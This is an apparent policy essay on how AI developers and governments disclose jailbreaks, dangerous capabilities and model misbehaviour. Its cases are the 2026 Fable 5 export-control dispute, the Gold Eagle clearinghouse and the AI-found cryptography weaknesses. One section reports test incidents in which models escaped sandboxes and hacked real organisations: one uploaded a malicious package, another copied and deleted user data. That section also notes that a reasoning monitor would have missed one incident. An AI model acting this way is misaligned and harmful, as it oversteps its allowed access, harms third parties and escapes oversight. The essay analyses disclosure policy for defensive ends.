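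Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and demanded that it fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

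Talks in Washington reached an impasse the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the total as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

### The government's case

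On 13 June, White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account. He said a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had found a way around the barrier between the public model and the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Sacks. He said the administration had issued the export order reluctantly and was "surprised that Anthropic hasn’t wanted to cooperate with a reasonable safety request" (quoted by the blogger Reece (2026)). He also argued that it is hard to call a jailbreak anything but serious if it lets people operate what Anthropic itself had described as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

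A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other sources told Fox that officials had described the release as the first test of the AI executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The order asks developers to share their most capable models with the government 30 days before release, according to Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026). Sharing is voluntary, and Fable 5 came out only seven days after the signing.

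The government had some reason to hold Anthropic to a high standard. The company had told the public that the model was safe to release because of its safeguards, so officials who heard that a major partner had bypassed them could reasonably want a quick answer. The two sides already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and officials were unhappy about a foreign company's access to Mythos.

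### Anthropic's account and Moussouris's criticism

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company believed the order was based on a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so under a law with a clear and transparent process. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

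During the suspension, Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Eight of them reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that a US export order can't stop people from using.

Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used software with known flaws and some new code with flaws planted in it, and that turning the model's answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work. Defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and a model that can't help with the first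 step is of little use for the other two.

Moussouris compared the order with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were so broadly worded that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

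Anthropic chose Moussouris, so she was not a wholly neutral reviewer, but the outside evidence mostly supports her. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do similar work, though most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Kahn also cites an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that choosing Moussouris, whom officials saw as a political opponent, had made matters worse. If both sides had agreed on a reviewer beforehand, they would have avoided that argument.

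### What is established

The dates, the order and the shutdown are not in dispute. The parties disagree about most of what happened in between.

| Question | Government side | Anthropic side | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Sacks: Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | A source close to the company: it never refused a fix | Anthropic resisted withdrawing the model; a refusal to repair it is unproven |
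| How much warning did it get? | Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation | 90 minutes, with no earlier sign of a security concern | Both sides describe calls on the Friday; no public record settles their timing |
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | An account from officials: the full cyber abilities of Mythos | Nothing that weaker models couldn't do | Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading favour the company; the government has published no evidence |
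| Had a Chinese group gained access? | Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected so | The White House never raised it in talks about the jailbreak | Unverified |

The first disagreement may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Officials gave the choice of fixing the problem or withdrawing the model, and nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. A company that argued about the severity and kept the model online might have thought it was discussing the problem, while officials might have taken this as a refusal.

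Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the suspension took little away from attackers. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report and the technique might have worked on harder ones. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only the probably harmless requests in its classifiers' safety margin. Its announcement, through which CAISI's findings became public, adds that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong.

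Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The outcome supports the second prediction more than the first. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same vulnerabilities. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworded version.

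The order did harm well beyond security work. The MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline, and several European politicians took the episode as a reason to stop depending on American models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the export powers for a service used over the internet. Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions might sometimes be justified but wanted "clear rules and consistent standards" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

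The damage to future reporting could be the most lasting. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. Finders may also hesitate to report. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched". A researcher who sees that one phone call can shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people might decide to tell nobody, or might threaten to make such a call to pressure a developer.

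To get the controls lifted and prevent a repeat, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat reports. It also began work on the severity scale that became CJS. These promises do not bind Anthropic's competitors.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

The executive order of 2 June also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* explains that the order put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and CISA released the software behind it a month later.

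Gold Eagle is meant to handle the large number of flaws that AI models find. Suppose three companies' AI tools find the same hidden password, one in the camera, one in the doorbell and one in the baby monitor. Gold Eagle should check the reports, recognise that they describe the same flaw and combine them. According to ExecutiveGov, a report that qualifies for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE, the platform where CERT/CC brings finders and makers together. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a maker to fix anything.

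At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, and promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before", but gave no numbers. It also didn't say who would run daily operations or how they would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A month later, experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) still couldn't tell how much the clearinghouse would help.

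Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a service that checked findings, removed duplicates and passed fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. She doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts to run it, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought that finders would still go to the maker first but that the government could usefully tell people what to do about a flaw. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter on Fable 5, saw no need for a new body because Congress had already given the job to CISA. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security services, and Chainguard runs its own coordination project, but whether CERT/CC has enough staff does not depend on their interests. CISA has since lost experience too. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, planned to start a new job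 in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Moussouris also suggested that the government record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. Recording just the median time from a report to a fix and the share of reports that are duplicates would help considerably.

Companies have legal reasons to hesitate. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, advises clients to consider whether regulators might use what they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection from lawsuits and regulators, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (September 2026), from the law firm Wiley, noted that the act was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

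The NSA's part in the clearinghouse raises the same worry as China's rule, that the government could use reported flaws for hacking. The agency defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, until someone stole and published the attack code. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that code to spread to many victims, including British hospitals. American officials decide whether to disclose such flaws in a formal review, but a maker that reports a flaw has no part in it. A written rule against using Gold Eagle's reports for hacking would give companies a better reason to take part.

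The Gold Eagle clearinghouse would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because it handles software flaws and the dispute was about how much a jailbreak mattered. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, but it did not set a deadline or say which office it would notify.

### When to tell a government, and with what

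The rules proposed below would apply to providers of hosted models. Their 24-hour and 72-hour limits come from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the rules fit the 45-day timetable for repairs.

| Situation | When the provider tells the government | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using the jailbreak in an attack that endangers lives or essential services | Within 24 hours, even if staff are still checking | What is happening, who is at risk and what the provider has blocked |
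| Staff have confirmed a severe jailbreak but found no misuse | Within 72 hours of grading it | The grade, the success rate, a comparison with other models, the result of the log search and the expected date of the repair |
| The jailbreak is minor | In quarterly totals | Numbers by class of harm and repair time |

The working prompts should stay with the provider unless a government testing centre needs them to check the claim. An agency can warn hospitals without knowing how the jailbreak works.

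By Anthropic's own comparison, Amazon's finding would have belonged in the last row, but the government would still have heard about it from Jassy. So the procedure also has to cover what an official does when someone other than the provider reports a jailbreak. The official should get the finding in writing, send it to the provider and ask a technical body such as CAISI to run the same tasks on other models. Testing a handful of vulnerabilities on eight models would probably take a few days. Meanwhile, the provider could block the disputed kind of request, which would inconvenience security professionals but leave the hospitals' service running.

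In return, a government should promise to:

- name one office that acknowledges reports and has staff who can assess them
- use the reports only for defence, and keep them from agencies that carry out hacking
- not treat a prompt report as evidence of wrongdoing, while remaining free to punish negligence that it can prove in other ways
- give written technical reasons before it orders a withdrawal, and time to answer them unless an attack is under way
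- apply the same threshold to every developer

Governments will not give up the power to act immediately in an emergency, nor should they. A jailbreak that was helping someone release a pathogen would justify an order within the hour. But the official who issued it could still put the reasons in writing the next day and have independent experts review them within the week. With that review, an order based on a narrow finding that other models could reproduce would have left the public without service for a few days at most, compared with nearly three weeks for Fable 5.

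A provider with users in many countries also has to decide which governments to tell. If an American provider tells only the US government, a British hospital depends on that government to pass on the warning. Sending the same summary to the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute would take little extra work, and a leak from either would add little risk because the summary leaves out the prompts.

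## Reporting dangerous capabilities and model misbehaviour

A provider that tells a government about a jailbreak can usually say when it will block the technique, but it often can't give a repair date for a dangerous capability, because the model is working as its developers built it. Suppose the next version of the imaginary chatbot can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospital ventilators. A ventilator maker's engineers could use this skill to find flaws and fix them. The provider can restrict who uses the model, but another developer's model may find the same flaws within months. Only the ventilator makers and hospitals can remove the flaws, so they need the warning too.

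A model misbehaves when it acts against its developer's intentions without anyone tricking it, for example by deleting a hospital's backups to finish a cleanup task sooner. The cause may lie in the model's training. The behaviour may appear only in certain settings, so a developer that repeats the task a hundred times in its own test environment may never see it.

| | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability | Misbehaviour |
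|---|---|---|---|
| What has failed | A safeguard | Possibly nothing | The model's training, or the limits on what it can reach |
| Who can act | The provider | The provider and the possible targets | The developer and anyone who gives the model access to their systems |
| Typical remedy | A new classifier | Restricted access and stronger defences at the targets | New training and tighter limits |
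| Most useful evidence | Success rate over many attempts | Comparison with other models and with experts | A full record of what the model saw and did, plus reruns |

### An early-warning system for capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) adapted coordinated disclosure to the reporting of dangerous AI capabilities after interviewing 66 experts. Their definition of a dual-use capability, taken from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, covers abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

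Under this plan, developers, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would all report to one coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the harm. These could include cloud companies and firms that make DNA to order. Each kind of risk would have a working group led by one agency, such as CISA for cyberattacks.

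O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, enough to pay for expert judgement but not for much laboratory work.

In the first worked example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security to prevent the model's theft. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems, and the operators fix them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

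This example favours the defenders because the developer makes the discovery before outsiders have access, and nobody else catches up for a year. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the real head start could be about half as long. Many hospital devices could not receive a fix in that time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the plan works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get access to it.

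Their second example has no quick fix. Academic testers find that a new version of a biological design tool can produce plausible designs for viruses. They tell the developer, or report to the coordinator themselves if the developer doesn't pass the finding on. Government laboratories check it, and DNA companies start developing screening that doesn't rely on an order's resemblance to known pathogens. Vaccine researchers may also be able to use the tool. O'Brien and colleagues suppose that many more groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

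Checking whether a model has a dangerous capability can be a crime, for instance if a finder makes a controlled substance to see whether the model's instructions work. The coordinator would therefore have to arrange legal protection for finders that a device maker's safe harbour could not provide.

Some of the experts warned that if only sudden jumps trigger a report, a series of small improvements could escape notice, as it could on the CJS scale. Regular measurements would catch this but would mean more work for everyone.

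President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty that O'Brien and colleagues had hoped to strengthen. The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, takes reports of software flaws but does not take reports of the model capabilities used to find them.

### Routine reports and urgent ones

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report regularly, so that officials already understand a model before an emergency. To protect trade secrets, developers would tell only governments about current and planned training runs, but would report test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to governments, other participating developers and independent experts. A developer could also hide its name from competitors, though not from governments.

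Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. Kolt and colleagues intend this rule to prevent companies from benefiting without taking part. It suits routine reports but is a bad rule for urgent warnings, because customers shouldn't be left exposed just because a company didn't contribute. CERT/CC tries to warn every affected device maker, including those that have never shared anything.

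Kolt (who did the work at Google DeepMind) and colleagues also concede that a duty to report test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly. A law could reduce this effect by protecting companies from liability for what they report and by requiring the tests as well as the reports.

The Frontier Model Forum, in its May 2026 brief, separates three activities that people often confuse:

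- Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, such as telling other developers that a model has a new hacking ability.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event.
- Incident response is the work of stopping the harm and recovering from it.

The distinction is useful because a law that requires reports does not create a team that can act on them. The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. But it would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, which is obviously in developers' interest because the company involved would decide whether anyone else heard about them.

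### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company's researchers independently to weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods and no company can fix them by recalling a product. Thousands of organisations may use the affected methods.

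| Date in 2026 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" (exact dates withheld) | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government |
| By 3 December | The US told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels |
| 2 December | US agencies told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use |
| 3 December | The British centre confirmed to journalists that a discovery was new and valid |
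| 5 December | The two companies told the public that the discoveries were theirs |

The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They disclosed that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

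A device embargo gives a small group of makers time to write a fix. Here the fix already exists, and the hard part is getting everyone who uses the old methods to replace them. The government could not tell all those people the details and still keep them secret, so it had to ask the public to act without them. There is no published deadline for releasing the details and no list of affected products. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw.

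The companies have a better reason for secrecy than most device makers. Naming an algorithm would tell other researchers, including hostile ones, where to look, and nobody can replace a widely used algorithm in a week. But without the name, a bank that uses a dozen algorithms can't tell which to replace first.

The National Security Agency's guidance offers a partial way around this. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance tells operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, some of which also protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a longer-key version of an established method, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. The agency did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its list, so operators can act on the guidance without learning which algorithm is weak.

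A weakness in encryption can justify an immediate change even before an attack is practical, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Device flaws rarely create this problem. Suppose an attack becomes practical in eight years and a hospital's records must stay private for ten. An eavesdropper who copies a record sent today will be able to read it while it still matters. If the hospital switches encryption in six months rather than four years, it exposes six months of records instead of four years of them.

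### Confusion and verification

The public warnings did not explain this well. On 30 November, two days before the agencies' notice, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. When the agencies then mentioned discoveries by AI companies, readers couldn't tell whether they meant the same research. The agencies could have prevented this confusion with one sentence in the notice. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British centre clarified a day later that the two were separate.

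The agencies' joint notice also described no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate National Security Agency notice called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both can be true if the danger is mainly to information that must stay secret for years.

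Lacking details, people online feared that someone had broken the encryption behind banking and that much of the internet had only days or weeks left, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Even after the joint statement, Johnson could not establish whether the findings weaken the affected methods slightly or defeat them completely. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). The companies could perhaps have told the public this themselves.

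Outsiders still have to take the findings on trust, although the British centre's confirmation is good evidence that they are real. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discussed earlier attacks that Anthropic had found with Claude Mythos Preview and explained how people can verify such results. Anyone can test an attack that takes a few hours by running the code and checking that it recovers secret keys. But if a result only makes an impractical attack somewhat faster, experts have to study the argument, and even if a computer has checked the proof, someone has to confirm that it proves the right claim.

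A company could demonstrate a complete attack without revealing how it works. Outside cryptographers would create a new key, and the company would return a message signed with it. They could do this in private and tell the public only that independent experts had confirmed the result. This test wouldn't work for a small speed-up, which a panel would have to examine under a confidentiality agreement.

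Anthropic published those earlier attacks openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because they affected no system in use. One was against HAWK, a proposed signature method, and the other was against a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that this is an ideal time for such research because the world is still choosing its new standards. A weakness is much easier to fix in a proposal than in a standard that billions of devices already depend on. Whether the affected system is in use is therefore a sensible test for publishing or withholding the attack method.

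### The test incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and it urged other developers to run similar searches.

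In August, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some records and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, about eight months after the earliest break-in. By then it had notified all the affected parties.

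In each test, Anthropic gave the model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. The models ran without the safeguards used in public products.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database |
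| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task |

Other developers found cases too. Meta confirmed one in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google had confirmed break-ins by its model. The UK AI Security Institute had also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security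 efforts* (2026).

The January incident went unnoticed until developers began looking for such cases. This is a strong reason to tell competitors about incidents quickly, because a developer that learns what went wrong elsewhere knows what to search for in its own records.

### An early account that was wrong

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task and had pursued it recklessly.

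The main evidence came from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its record and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

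Developers should publish the facts early, label the explanation as provisional and correct it later, as Anthropic did. The Forum could cite Anthropic's correction as support for its warning about hasty reports, but if Anthropic had waited until September, other developers would have had weeks less to check their own tests.

The case also shows that misbehaviour is hard to express as a single rate. The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the records in the first search. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The rate in the records is low mainly because few tests offered a similar opportunity, while the simulated rates may not predict what a model would do outside a simulation. A report should give both kinds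 of rate and describe the setting for each.

Outsiders can check some of the assessment:

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 had clear signs that the internet was real | Anyone, because Anthropic published the full record of that run |
| The models entered particular systems | The affected organisations, if they kept logs |
| Stronger hints barely changed Mythos 5's actions | People who can run the model without its safeguards |
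| The large scan found no other serious case | METR, at least in part |

Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. An outside check of the scan matters because one of Anthropic's monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Claude's scan of the 9.2 million records could have a similar weakness, although it found all four known cases.

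### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since let outside evaluators work more closely with their staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

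OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator can learn of a capability before release and search internal records for misbehaviour, whereas someone who tests a camera at home normally sees it only after it goes on sale. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these evaluators need the company's permission to be there. The companies could strengthen the arrangement by publishing the number of redactions and the reason for each, and by limiting any delay to a fixed period such as 45 days.

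METR works at both companies and might notice the same problem at each. Its agreements should let it warn one company about a danger it has seen at the other without revealing trade secrets.

### Whether to announce a capability

Announcing that a model can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography can give competitors and hostile governments a good reason to spend money on trying it themselves. Secrecy offers less protection if they are likely to succeed anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer could do the same.

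Companies also benefit from describing their models as dangerous. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that it would limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who hear that a model is too powerful for general release also hear that it is powerful. The warning can still be true, and the UK AI Security Institute's own tests later supported OpenAI's rating, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Outside tests like these are the best way to check whether a company's warning is justified.

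Repeated alarms can wear out the people who need to respond. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital can do little with such a warning unless it also learns which systems to fix first.

Silence about a dangerous capability is usually worse than disclosure when the possible targets can protect themselves, because they lose time to prepare and other developers don't know to check their own models for it. When the targets can do little, as with some biological dangers, the developer should tell the relevant agencies and vaccine researchers first and keep any public notice very general.

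A developer should disclose misbehaviour in a different order. It should tell the affected organisations as soon as it can identify them, because they may have to change passwords or restore data. It should tell other developers within days, particularly those that use the same testing company. Publishing what happened seldom helps an attacker, as long as the developer removes any working attack code and stolen data from the records.

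A public notice about a capability should contain:

- the kind of system at risk, as precisely as is safe
- what defenders should do, and by when
- who outside the company has confirmed the finding
- what the company is withholding, and why
- the date of the next update

The December statement gave defenders something to do and listed some of what the companies were withholding. It included no outside confirmation, which came from a British official instead, and it gave no date for further news. Promising a date would not have helped attackers, and it would have given banks, hospitals and worried customers a reason to wait for facts.
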